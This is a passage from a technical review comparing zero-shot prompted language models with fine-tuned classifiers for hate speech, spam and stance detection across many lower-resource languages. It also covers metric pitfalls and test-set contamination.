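*AfriHate* (Muhammad and colleagues, 2025) covers tweets in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers as hateful, abusive or neutral. The best trained classifier was AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder adapted to African languages and fine-tuned on all 15 datasets together, with an average F1 of 0.78. In zero-shot tests, GPT-4o averaged 0.63 and Llama-3.1-70B averaged 0.37. Each prompted score is the mean over five prompts, not the score of the best prompt.

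GPT-4o trailed by 32 points in both Zulu and Tigrinya and by 25 in Hausa, but by only 3 in Nigerian Pidgin. It led by 1 point in Yoruba and by 10 in Algerian Arabic. The Algerian training set had only 716 tweets, while most of the others had between 2,500 and 5,000.

The trained classifiers were much worse than GPT-4o at detecting hate speech in Yoruba and Algerian Arabic. The Yoruba dataset has only 150 hateful tweets. An encoder trained on Yoruba alone had an F1 of 0.07 on the hateful class, but scored above 0.80 on abusive and neutral tweets. GPT-4o, with 20 examples in its prompt, reached 0.53 on hate. In Algerian Arabic the corresponding scores were 0.27 and 0.71. A platform concerned mainly with hate speech would prefer GPT-4o in both languages, whichever model scored higher overall.

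*AfriHate* labels its averages as macro-F1, but they look more like weighted F1. In one training run, the multilingual classifier scored 0.84, 0.12 and 0.82 on the three Yoruba classes. Macro-F1 is the plain average of those scores, 0.59, but the main results give 0.74. Averaging the class scores over all 15 languages gives 0.74 for the trained classifier and 0.68 for GPT-4o with 20 examples, compared with 0.78 and 0.72 in the main results. The trained classifier leads by about 6 points either way.

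The size of the gap is less certain, because a 15-point advantage for trained classifiers shrinks to a few points in a second set of results on the same data. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports that GPT-4o averages 0.64 across the same 15 languages and that six fine-tuned encoders average between 0.65 and 0.69. One of these encoders, AfroXLMR, averaged 0.76 in *AfriHate*. Its score falls from 0.82 to 0.51 in Xhosa and from 0.83 to 0.55 in Zulu, two languages with very few hateful tweets. A classifier that scores 0.80 on two classes and never recognises the third has a macro-F1 of 0.53, so the encoder may not have learned the hateful class in the second set of training runs. A different F1 formula may also contribute to the drops.

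*Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) reports worse results for prompting in Ethiopian languages. It tested models on 1,000 TikTok and YouTube comments in each of Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya, half of them hateful, with six labelled examples in the prompt. The best F1 on the hateful class was 0.67, from Mistral-7B in Amharic. Its recall was 100% and its precision 51%, which means it flagged about 986 of the 1,000 comments, and flagging all of them would give the same F1. GPT-4o erred the other way in Afaan Oromo, where it caught only 8% of hateful comments, compared with 86% of hateful posts in English.

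The study has no trained classifier for comparison, and some of its results are odd. Qwen-7B flagged 32% of the hateful Tigrinya comments but 59% of the harmless ones, which is much worse than guessing. Either the labels are unreliable or the two groups of comments differ in some other way that caused the errors. The results for DeepSeek-7B and a 12-billion-parameter Llama 3 are also identical to each other in both Tigrinya and English, probably because of a copying error. The study supports the general finding that these models did far better in English, but its exact scores deserve less trust than those of Gaim and colleagues.

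### Roman Urdu and Bengali

The largest reported gains from training come from Roman Urdu. In *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, Zubair, Saeed and colleagues (2026) used 72,771 social-media comments, of which 18% were toxic. They tested five open language models and multilingual BERT on a fifth of the comments, before and after LoRA tuning on 60% of the data. The paper doesn't specify which F1 it uses, but the figures fit macro-F1.

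| Model | "Zero-shot" F1 | F1 after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.32 | 0.75 or 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.15 | 0.82 |

Falcon has two scores because the paper gives different figures in different places. The lower score may be the mistake, because it is identical to one of DeepSeek's in every column.

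A program that flagged nothing would have a macro-F1 of 0.45 on this data, which is higher than the untrained scores of Falcon, Llama and Gemma. Llama-3-8B's accuracy of 22% and average recall of 0.49 imply that it flagged about nine in ten comments, toxic or not. Llama-3.2 3B failed similarly on Tigrinya, but the cause may be different. Zubair and colleagues describe feeding each comment to the model and taking the most probable class, without mentioning a prompt. Multilingual BERT can't follow written instructions, so its class probabilities probably came from an output layer that hadn't learned the task. If the other models were run the same way, their low scores are weak evidence of how well they would answer a clear question in a prompt.

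The tuned scores are easier to interpret. Even Gemma-2B reached 0.91 when tuned on about 43,700 labelled comments. Labels seem to matter more than model size, since an earlier ensemble of trained classifiers that Zubair and colleagues cite had already reached 0.86 on this corpus. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a follow-up on the same comments, raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.56 to 0.67 by adding examples to the prompt, which is still far below 0.94.

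LoRA gave similar results in Bengali. Islam and Ameen (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Low-Resource Languages*, tuned three open models on about 40,000 comments, half of them hateful. Llama-3.2-3B reached an F1 of 0.92, Mistral-7B 0.89 and Gemma-3-4B 0.80. With only a prompt, the same Llama model had labelled nearly every Tigrinya comment abusive. The languages differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it shows that a model with a poor zero-shot result can still be a suitable basis for a classifier.

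Islam and Ameen tested the models only after tuning, so their study doesn't measure the gap between prompting and training. They list a score of 0.91 for a much smaller neural network that other researchers trained on the same dataset in 2022. A platform that already has 40,000 Bengali labels may gain only about 0.01 by replacing such a network with a 3-billion-parameter language model.

### Why prompting won in Danish

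Danish has about six million speakers and only one public dataset of offensive posts. The dataset contains 3,289 posts from Facebook and Reddit, of which 425 (13%) are offensive. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare prompted models with three fine-tuned versions of BERT (multilingual, Danish and Scandinavian). The prompted models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, all from 2024.

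The data has two splits. Split A uses 80% of the posts for training and 10% for testing, while split B uses 60% and 30%. There is also a balanced version with 425 offensive and 425 other posts. The table shows the best F1 on the offensive class for each approach.

| Approach | 13% offensive, split A | 13% offensive, split B | Balanced, split A | Balanced, split B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
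| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Language model, zero-shot | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Language model after LoRA | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The balanced BERT scores exclude the Scandinavian version, which scored 0.66 by flagging every post. In all four columns, a zero-shot model beats the best fine-tuned BERT. The same language models improve a great deal after LoRA tuning, so training still helps. The surprising result is therefore BERT's weakness, which several features of the experiment help to explain.

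BERT may have trailed the prompted models partly because it had few offensive posts to learn from. It had 340 in split A and 255 in split B, compared with 6,980 abusive training comments in the Tigrinya study. But this shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Ghorbanpour and colleagues found that encoders overtook prompting after a few hundred labelled posts in total, harmless ones included. Adl Zarabi and colleagues trained only small LoRA adapters inside BERT, and they suggest that a more thorough training method might narrow the gap.

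Seven in eight training posts were harmless, so a classifier could get most of them right by never flagging anything. Giving more weight to errors on offensive posts counteracts this, but some BERT runs still gave nearly the same answer every time. The researchers retrained these up to five times and kept the attempt with the highest F1 on the test posts, so the BERT scores are, if anything, too high. Balancing the training data didn't solve the problem either. BERT classifiers trained this way scored at most 0.27 on the natural mix, while the best language model trained this way scored 0.70.

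Choosing the prompt after testing helped the language models. Adl Zarabi and colleagues tried 11 prompt patterns on each of the four models. In split A, Qwen scored 0.45 when the prompt described it as an expert moderator, but 0.09 when the prompt supplied a definition of offensive language. Only four of the 44 combinations of model and prompt beat the Danish BERT's 0.39.

Unreadable answers don't explain the result. The scoring program counted them as "not offensive", and they made up 21.5% of the answers in that class. Most came from particular combinations of model and prompt. For example, 96% of Gemma's answers were unreadable when the prompt asked what the post's author was trying to do. Recalculating macro-F1 on readable answers alone raised Gemma's average from 0.59 to 0.66 on balanced data. It changed the other untuned models' averages by at most 2 points, and on the natural mix it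 changed none by more than 1 point.

The lead is also uncertain because the test sets are small. Split A has 329 test posts, about 43 of them offensive. Qwen detected 56% of these, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so a 6-point lead in F1 could easily be due to chance. The lead also appears in Split B, which is three times larger, but both splits come from the same small dataset.

The strongest reason for caution is that a simple statistical classifier from 2020 scored higher than any zero-shot model here. This classifier, a logistic regression, was the best system reported when the dataset was published, with an F1 of 0.48 on offensive posts. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the logistic regression used a different split and a slightly larger release of the data. Still, the Danish study doesn't show that prompting beats training in general, only that it can beat a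 poorly trained BERT.

### Newer models

Most of these comparisons use GPT-4o or open models from 2024. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of GPT-OSS-Safeguard, open models that OpenAI released in late 2025 and trained to judge text against a written policy. These models are therefore somewhat specialised in moderation, but not in the study's languages or task. The study covers gender-based abuse, including threats and the publication of private details, in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Women from the regions studied labelled the posts, and about 42% of the posts in the comparison were abusive.

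On the abusive class, the better Safeguard model had an F1 of 0.73 in Arabic, 0.68 in French and 0.52 in Swahili. Encoders fine-tuned on these posts and earlier datasets reached 0.82, 0.74 and 0.68. The 16-point gap in Swahili is about as large as GPT-4o's in Tigrinya. Far more text exists in French than in Swahili, but the models still made errors on African French, partly because of local slang. For example, the fine-tuned multilingual encoder flagged a harmless post containing "go facile", an insult for a promiscuous woman that some speakers have reclaimed.

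In Swahili, the encoder had a higher F1 but raised many more false alarms. It caught 78% of abusive posts, compared with 39% for the larger Safeguard model, but it also flagged 32% of harmless posts, compared with 8%. It flagged two-thirds of harmless posts that mention women or gender. If only 5% of posts were abusive and the overall detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the encoder's F1 would fall to about 0.20 and Safeguard's to 0.27, putting the prompted model ahead. Neither model would be good enough to remove posts by itself.

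The most recent general-purpose model in these studies is GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran it zero-shot on a representative sample of tweets, where it achieved high recall only at very low precision. The studies don't show how a general-purpose model released in 2026 would compare with a classifier trained on the same language.

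### The gaps side by side

A positive gap in the table means the trained model scored higher. The studies use different kinds of F1 and different shares of harmful posts, so the gaps are only roughly comparable across rows. The table omits the Ethiopian and Bengali studies because each tested only one of the two approaches.

| Study | Languages and test | Kind of F1 | Prompted | Trained | Gap in points |
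|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbanpour and colleagues | Eight languages, real posts | Macro | Best of four open models: 0.54–0.76 | Encoders: 0.52–0.93 | −4 to +18 |
| Ghorbanpour and colleagues | Seven languages, HateCheck | Macro | Best of four open models: 0.66–0.86 | Encoders: 0.25–0.74 | −58 to −9 |
| Ng and colleagues | Eight languages, constructed sentences | Not specified | o3: 0.80–0.89 | Best LoRA-tuned open model: 0.66–0.89 | −17 to +3 |
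| Gaim and colleagues | Tigrinya, balanced | Macro | GPT-4o: 0.71 | TiRoBERTa: 0.87 | +16 |
| *AfriHate* | 15 African languages, average | Probably weighted | GPT-4o: 0.63 | AfroXLMR-76L: 0.78 | +15 |
| *AfroXLMR-Social* | Same 15 languages, average | Not specified | GPT-4o: 0.64 | Encoders: 0.65–0.69 | +1 to +5 |
| Zubair and colleagues | Roman Urdu, 18% toxic | Apparently macro | Mistral-7B, possibly without a prompt: 0.56 | Mistral-7B with LoRA: 0.94 | +38 |
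| Adl Zarabi and colleagues | Danish, 13% offensive, splits A and B | Offensive class | Best of four open models: 0.45 and 0.42 | BERT: 0.39 and 0.35 | −6 and −7 |
| Adl Zarabi and colleagues | Danish, 13% offensive, splits A and B | Offensive class | Best of four open models: 0.45 and 0.42 | Language models with LoRA: 0.62 and 0.56 | +17 and +14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Levantine Arabic, African French, Swahili | Abusive class | GPT-OSS-Safeguard: 0.52–0.73 | Encoders: 0.68–0.82 | +6 to +16 |

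## What each model has already seen of the test data

Most of the trained classifiers described so far learned from the same dataset the test posts came from, because researchers usually split one dataset at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest. If the dataset's annotators labelled nearly every joke about one party's leader as hate, a classifier can learn to do the same, whereas a prompted model gets only a short definition of hate.

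This makes the comparison unequal but not necessarily unfair. A platform that trains a classifier on its own moderators' decisions wants the classifier to pick up their habits. The advantage is misleading only if the platform's posts or rules differ from those in the dataset.

The prompted model's training data may include the test set, because developers train large language models on text from the web, where researchers also publish their test sets. This overlap, called contamination, can involve the posts alone or the posts with their labels. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score can overstate how well it would do on new posts.

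### Training in one language and testing in another

*When Does Hate Transfer?* shows how much a classifier depends on its training data. For each of 14 languages, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, on one hate-speech dataset. They then tested every copy in all 14 languages. The table gives macro-F1 for the copies tested in the language they were trained on, for two ways of combining languages, and for two models given only a prompt.

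| Language | GPT-4o, zero-shot | Llama-3-8B, zero-shot | Llama tuned on own language | Llama tuned on all 14 | Llama tuned on related group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Bengali | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| English | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| French | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
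| German | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Hindi | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Indonesian | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Korean | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Malay | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Persian | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Spanish | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Turkish | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 | – |
| Urdu | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

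Llama averages 0.85 when tuned on the language it is tested on, while both prompted models average 0.65. The gap is largest in Urdu, where the posts are in Roman Urdu and GPT-4o scores 0.45, below the 0.48 that tossing a coin would give. This may be partly because the dataset's definition of hate covers ordinary profanity. A classifier can learn that definition from the labels, but a prompt to look for hate speech doesn't convey it.

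Scores vary much more when the training and test languages differ. The Urdu model gets 0.85 in Hindi, the same as the Hindi model. But the Bengali model gets 0.42 in German, and the Chinese model gets 0.38 in Arabic. Giving every post the same label scores 0.33 on a balanced test set, so a classifier that scores in the 0.30s is probably giving nearly every post the same label.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-4B (2025) and published all 196 scores. These average 0.82 when the training and test languages match and 0.51 when they don't. The instruction-following version of Gemma, given only a prompt, averages 0.56. A platform that fine-tuned this model on another language picked at random would do slightly worse, on average, than one that only wrote a prompt. Training on the best other language for each test language gives an average of 0.74 and beats the prompted Gemma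 in every language except English and German. But a platform needs some labelled posts in its own language to know which training language is best.

Linguistic similarity partly predicts the cross-language scores, with a rank correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.35 for overlap in the years when researchers collected the posts. Difference in dataset size is a weaker predictor (−0.19). Models often recognise open slurs and death wishes even when trained on a distant language, but the Urdu model missed sarcasm that the Bengali model caught.

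#### Pooling languages

Training one model on all 14 languages raises the score in English, Spanish, French and German, but lowers it by 16 points in Persian and Malay, 13 in Bengali and 12 in Hindi. Persian supplies only about 2,000 of the 97,000 training posts, so other languages' labelling habits could easily outweigh its own. But unequal amounts of data aren't the whole explanation, because Persian still loses 13 points, Malay 15 and Bengali 10 when every language supplies 2,000 posts.

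Training on smaller groups of languages works better. The researchers formed five groups: Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian; Urdu, Hindi and Bengali; Indonesian and Malay; Korean and Chinese; and the four western European languages. Compared with training on one language, grouping adds about 3 points on average, and no language scores lower. The paper's text gives an average gain of 5.6, but its table doesn't support that figure. The Persian gain amounts to about seven of the 230 test posts.

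The gains may also be overstated, because the researchers chose the groups by looking at scores on the same test sets. They acknowledge this, and as a partial check they removed each language in turn from the training data of the three largest groups. In the Persian group, the scores are the same with and without the removed language. That would mean Arabic posts add nothing to a model tested on Arabic, which reaches 0.93 without them. Gemma-3 scored no higher than 0.67 in Arabic when trained on any other single language, so an error in the table seems at least as likely. For Hindi and Bengali, the researchers report gains of 3 points in this check, but over own-language scores of 0.80 and 0.70 instead of the 0.85 and 0.79 in the main results. Compared with the main results, the model trained without Hindi scores 2 points lower and the one trained without Bengali scores 6 points lower.

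All these scores come from test sets with a far higher share of hateful posts than a real platform has. The share is between 47% and 52% in 12 of the 14 sets, 30% in Urdu and 62% in Spanish. If the Bengali model, which has a macro-F1 of 0.79, caught 79% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 21% of the others, its F1 on the hateful class would be only 0.27 on a platform where 5% of posts are hateful.

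### Testing on another dataset in the same language

Each language in that study has only one dataset, so the Bengali and German results also differ in platform, topics and annotators. To isolate the advantage of a familiar dataset, a study needs several datasets in one language. The two best experiments of this kind use English.

In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets and called the result HIPPO. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets, then trained nine more versions, each without the training posts from one of those nine. The table compares these models with the untuned Qwen3-4B and GPT-5 mini (2025), both prompted zero-shot. The scores are mostly macro-F1.

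| Tasks | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | Qwen3-4B, zero-shot | Tuned without the test dataset | Tuned with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Five main yes/no questions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| HatEval follow-up questions | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Over all 17 tasks, tuning adds 20 points if the model has trained on the test dataset and 6 if it hasn't, so about 70% of the gain depends on having trained on that dataset. The 17 tasks include rewriting toxic sentences and sorting posts into fine categories, which are hard to learn from other datasets. The five tasks of judging whether a post is hateful, offensive, sexist or misogynous are closer to a moderator's basic question. On those five, about half the gain remains when the model hasn't trained on the test dataset. GPT-5 mini scores slightly higher than the tuned model in that case, but 4 points lower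 when the tuned model has trained on the dataset.

In six of the 17 tasks, the model tuned on other datasets did worse than the untuned one. Three of these tasks involve deciding whether a post has a specific target. In HatEval, only individuals count as targets, while other datasets also include groups, so the model learned the wrong rule from the other datasets.

English training didn't carry over well to other languages either. Edman and colleagues found that the fully tuned model classified non-English posts worse than the untuned one. On HateCheck, the fully tuned model was weakest in Arabic and Hindi, and it did especially badly on slurs. A version tuned on only 1,000 examples from each dataset roughly matched the untuned model on classification and usually beat it on HateCheck.

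In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of model. They trained on one of three English datasets and tested on that dataset and four others. Their measure is AUC, the probability that a model gives a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the proportion of hateful posts in a dataset does not affect the measure. The table shows BERT and Gemma-3-27B, an open model from 2025 that is more than 200 times the size of BERT.

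| Training dataset | BERT: same dataset | BERT: other four | Tuned Gemma: same dataset | Tuned Gemma: other four | Zero-shot Gemma: those four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| HateXplain | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Stormfront | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

BERT loses 13 to 18 points on unfamiliar datasets and falls behind the prompted Gemma. Tuned Gemma loses less and stays ahead of its prompted version, so training can teach a large model something about hate speech in general. But Mistral-24B, tuned on HateXplain, scored 0.92 on that dataset and 0.52 on HateCheck, hardly better than chance.

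AUC probably understates the drop in performance a platform would notice, because it measures only how well a model ranks posts, not whether the threshold for flagging them is well placed. A classifier trained on data in which half the posts were hateful may rank a new platform's posts quite well and still flag far too many. Girón and colleagues point out that a small amount of labelled data is enough to reset the threshold.

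The paper also proposes a way to make a classifier less dependent on one dataset. A language model answers ten yes/no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group, uses a slur or merely quotes someone else. A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules, learns from labelled posts how to combine the answers. The tree's input doesn't include the post's words, so it can't learn that a particular politician's name predicts hate. With Gemma-3-27B, this method scores 0.85 to 0.88 on unfamiliar datasets, well above the single prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning still does better in two of the three cases. Each question comes with a few worked examples, so the method isn't zero-shot, and it takes ten model calls per post.

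The first premise therefore holds, at least in English. Much of a trained classifier's lead there comes from training on examples from the same dataset as the test data, and for a small encoder this can account for the whole lead. Neither experiment covers a lower-resource language, and many such languages don't have a second dataset to test on.

### How researchers look for contamination

The simplest check is to search the training data for the test set. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) searched FineWeb-2, the largest public collection of Korean web text, for the questions in its Korean mathematics benchmark. This method can't rule out contamination in a model whose developers keep its training data secret. A search for the original wording would also miss translated test sets, which *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) used to deliberately contaminate two multilingual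 models.

Another approach is to give the model the start of a test example and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) explain in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* that a negative result proves little, because some commercial models have filters that stop them repeating training text, and training on a test set can raise a model's score without making it memorise whole examples.

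The third method tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's examples in their published order than in a random order. A model trained on the published file may do so, but for a model that has never been exposed to the file, the published order should be no more probable than a random shuffle. The method requires access to these probabilities, which open models provide.

*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram, 2024) applied the order test to seven open models, including versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on seven multilingual benchmarks. It compared each benchmark's original order with 768 shuffles and found signs of contamination in 45 of the 49 model-benchmark pairs. The test doesn't show how much of a benchmark a model has seen or whether its score rose as a result. It also assumes that order carries no information.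 If neighbouring questions refer to the same passage, even a model that has never seen the benchmark will assign the published order a higher probability. That can't easily explain every result, because the same test had found no sign of contamination in three older models on two of the benchmarks.

Those seven benchmarks test translation, summarisation, question answering and similar skills, but not moderation. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), which gathers contamination findings for ten models, covers the same seven. No audit in this report tests whether a model has trained on a hate, abuse, spam or stance dataset in a lower-resource language.

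### What is known about moderation datasets

The closest evidence is on how much evaluation data researchers gave OpenAI. Until March 2023, they could use ChatGPT only through its website, and OpenAI's policy allowed the company to train on what users typed there. Balloccu and colleagues reviewed 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and found that 90 had used the website. This gave OpenAI about 4.7 million examples from 263 datasets, sometimes with the correct labels.

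Several of these datasets are for moderation or stance detection, mostly in English. Researchers submitted more than 95% of the test posts from two stance datasets, SemEval-2016 Task 6 and P-Stance, more than 95% of a test portion of the SMS Spam Collection, and between 5% and 50% of the Implicit Hate Corpus. OpenAI may not have trained on any of this, but because it could have, a later GPT model's high zero-shot score on these datasets is weaker evidence of how well it handles posts it hasn't seen.

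Contamination is a less likely explanation for the results in lower-resource languages. Gaim and colleagues published their Tigrinya labels in 2025, after OpenAI had released the version of GPT-4o they tested. The Bengali dataset in *When Does Hate Transfer?* has been public since 2020, but GPT-4o scores only 0.53 on it, so any exposure can't have helped much. Contamination is more plausible for HateCheck, which appeared in 2021, before all the language models that Ghorbanpour and colleagues prompted. Those models did far better on it than on real posts. Models released in 2026 could have seen all of these test sets.

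Edman and colleagues distinguish contamination where a model has seen only the test posts from contamination where it has also seen their labels. The first kind is very likely for any public dataset of tweets, and it also affects encoders pre-trained on tweets. Seeing the labels matters more, because they contain the annotators' decisions.

A suspiciously high score can also come from a mistake in the experiment. In *LLMs and Finetuning*, Nasir, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on the internal representations of Llama-7B and Vicuna-7B, two open models from 2023. The classifiers' F1 scores are almost all above 0.95 on nine English datasets, even when the training and test datasets differ. For example, a classifier trained on Reddit posts gets 0.99 on posts from Gab, another social network, even though human annotators rarely agree with each other that well.

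Nasir and colleagues suspected that the models had seen some of the datasets in pre-training. Reviewers pointed out that each classifier was also trained on 2,000 posts and then tested on the full dataset, including those 2,000. In the smallest dataset, those posts made up two-thirds of the test data. But this overlap doesn't explain the high scores across datasets. The paper describes putting each post into a template with instruction, input and output fields before giving it to the model. If the output field contained the correct label, the classifier only had to copy it. The researchers couldn't reproduce their results three months later and now recommend strictly separate training and test sets.

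### Choosing a test that fits the platform

A platform with its own labelled posts should train and test on posts from that platform. What the classifier learns about local topics and moderators will then also help with future posts. A random split can still exaggerate this benefit by putting the same news story or author in both the training and test sets. Training on older posts and testing on later ones from different accounts comes closer to actual use.

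A platform with no labelled data has to choose between prompting a model and using a classifier trained on someone else's data. It needs to compare them on a dataset the classifier was not trained on, because the classifier's score on test data from its own training dataset is a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere. In English, the evidence suggests that prompting a large model works better than using a BERT-sized classifier trained on other data, though a large model tuned on other datasets may beat both. For a language such as Bengali, a classifier trained on a related language might also do well, but cross-language scores vary so widely that deploying one untested is risky.

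Either platform can largely avoid contamination by testing on recent posts whose labels it has never published and using a service that doesn't train on customers' data. The platform without training labels would still have to label a few hundred posts for the test.

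## Spam and stance detection

Spam and stance often depend on information outside the text, whereas a moderator can usually tell whether a post is hateful by reading it. Whether a message is spam may depend on who sent it, how many copies they sent and where its link leads. Stance depends on the target, which can be a person, policy or claim the post is for or against. The same post can support one target and oppose another.

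The evidence on stance detection is much better than the evidence on spam detection. Almost nobody seems to have tested prompted models and trained filters on the same spam in a lower-resource language. In recent studies of Arabic stance detection, prompted models did about as well as trained classifiers on familiar topics and usually better on new ones.

### What the text of a spam message leaves out

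An invented text message reads: "I sent 5,000 shillings to your number by mistake, please send it back." It contains no link, insult or advertisement. The sender may have mistyped a number, or may have sent the same message to 10,000 people that morning. A reader who knows the local mobile-money scams would be suspicious, but only the sender's record could show which happened.

Spam detectors cannot always rely on links. According to *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on fraudulent text messages, 64% of the messages in one phishing dataset contain a web address, compared with only 7% in a Bengali dataset that mixes spam with ordinary messages.

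Some spam datasets use more than the text. *Policy-Based Spam Detection of Tweets Dataset*, a collection of over 1.1 million Urdu tweets, assigns labels with a program that uses a count for each username, so a model that receives only the text cannot reliably reproduce them. *AraSpam*, a study of Arabic spam on Twitter, labels tweets and accounts separately because a legitimate account can post spam. It also collects tweets from different periods, since spam changes over time and a filter trained on old campaigns may miss new ones.

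### The Chinese, Turkish and Arabic datasets

The Chinese dataset CCS shows how spammers disguise their wording. *Detect Camouflaged Spam Content via StoneSkipping* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used about 98,000 text messages and 75,000 product reviews, just under half of them spam. In one message, the spammer replaced the character for "red" (红) in "red packet", a gift of money, with the similar-looking character for "river" (江). The spammer also disguised the name of the messaging app WeChat with a character that looks and sounds like the correct one. A Chinese reader can still understand the message, but a filter searching for "WeChat" finds nothing. A character in this dataset has 297 such variants on average, so listing every disguise in advance is hardly practical.

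The disguised characters appear only in the test data, so a filter has to handle substitutions it was not trained on. A filter that represented characters only by the text they usually appear in had an F1 of 0.77 on text messages and 0.56 on reviews. Flagging everything as spam would score 0.66 and 0.63. Correcting the spelling first gave 0.73 and 0.55.

Jiang and colleagues instead built a network that links characters that look or sound alike. A program takes random walks through the network and gives each character a list of numbers similar to those of its neighbours, so the character for "river" ends up close to the one for "red". The filter combines these numbers with information about meaning and context. Its F1 score was 0.83 on text messages and 0.82 on reviews.

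"Spam" also means different things in the two halves of CCS. In the text messages it is mostly false advertising and scams, while in the reviews it is mostly abuse. One review labelled as spam tells someone to die soon and calls them a psychopath. A prompted model that applied an ordinary definition of spam would not label this review as spam, and its answer would count as an error.

The Turkish dataset contains 330 spam e-mails and 496 normal ones from several personal accounts. With so few inboxes, a trained filter might learn to recognise the owners' friends and employers rather than spam. The Arabic dataset, ASHT, is much larger, with 132,421 tweets. Kaddoura and Henno (2024) collected them between 27 January and 10 March 2021 and describe them in *Dataset of Arabic Spam and Ham Tweets* ("ham" means non-spam). Because the tweets span only six weeks, a random split could easily put near-copies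 of the same advertisement in both the training and test sets.

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) tested culture-tuned models on samples from all three datasets, asking whether each text was a "spam tweet". The Turkish texts were e-mails, so a model could truthfully answer no even for spam. On the Chinese sample, their model tuned on Chinese survey answers had a macro-F1 of 0.61, while two other language models, SeaLLM and Taiwan LLM, scored 0.36 and 0.34, little better than giving every text the same label. The filters of Jiang and colleagues scored higher, but they were trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples. The scores are also not directly comparable, because the test samples differ and the kind of F1 probably does too.

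### Prompted models and trained filters on spam

The closest recent test of prompted models covers phishing, e-mail meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three models on 170 legitimate and 9 phishing e-mails translated into Bengali, Chinese and Hindi. The table shows the share of legitimate e-mails that each model wrongly flagged.

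| Model | English | Average of Bengali, Chinese and Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 24.1% | 43.3% |

In Bengali, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 30.6% of legitimate e-mails, and its precision was 14.8%. These figures imply that it caught all 9 phishing e-mails and also flagged 52 legitimate ones, which gives an F1 of 18 / (18 + 52) = 0.26. The English figures are consistent with 8 phishing e-mails caught and 4 false alarms, an F1 of 0.76, so the lower Bengali score comes from false alarms rather than missed phishing. Awkward wording is a familiar sign of phishing, so the translation may have caused some of these false alarms. The test is also weak evidence about local scams, because translation changes the language of an e-mail but not the fraud it describes. With only 9 phishing e-mails, even perfect recall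 has a 95% Wilson interval of 0.70 to 1.00.

Trained filters often score much higher, but on different data. The review of SMS phishing lists a score of 0.9986 for a Swahili filter from 2022, which counts the words in a message and labels it by a vote among many decision trees. The dataset is private, so outsiders can't check whether the test set contains near-copies of training messages.

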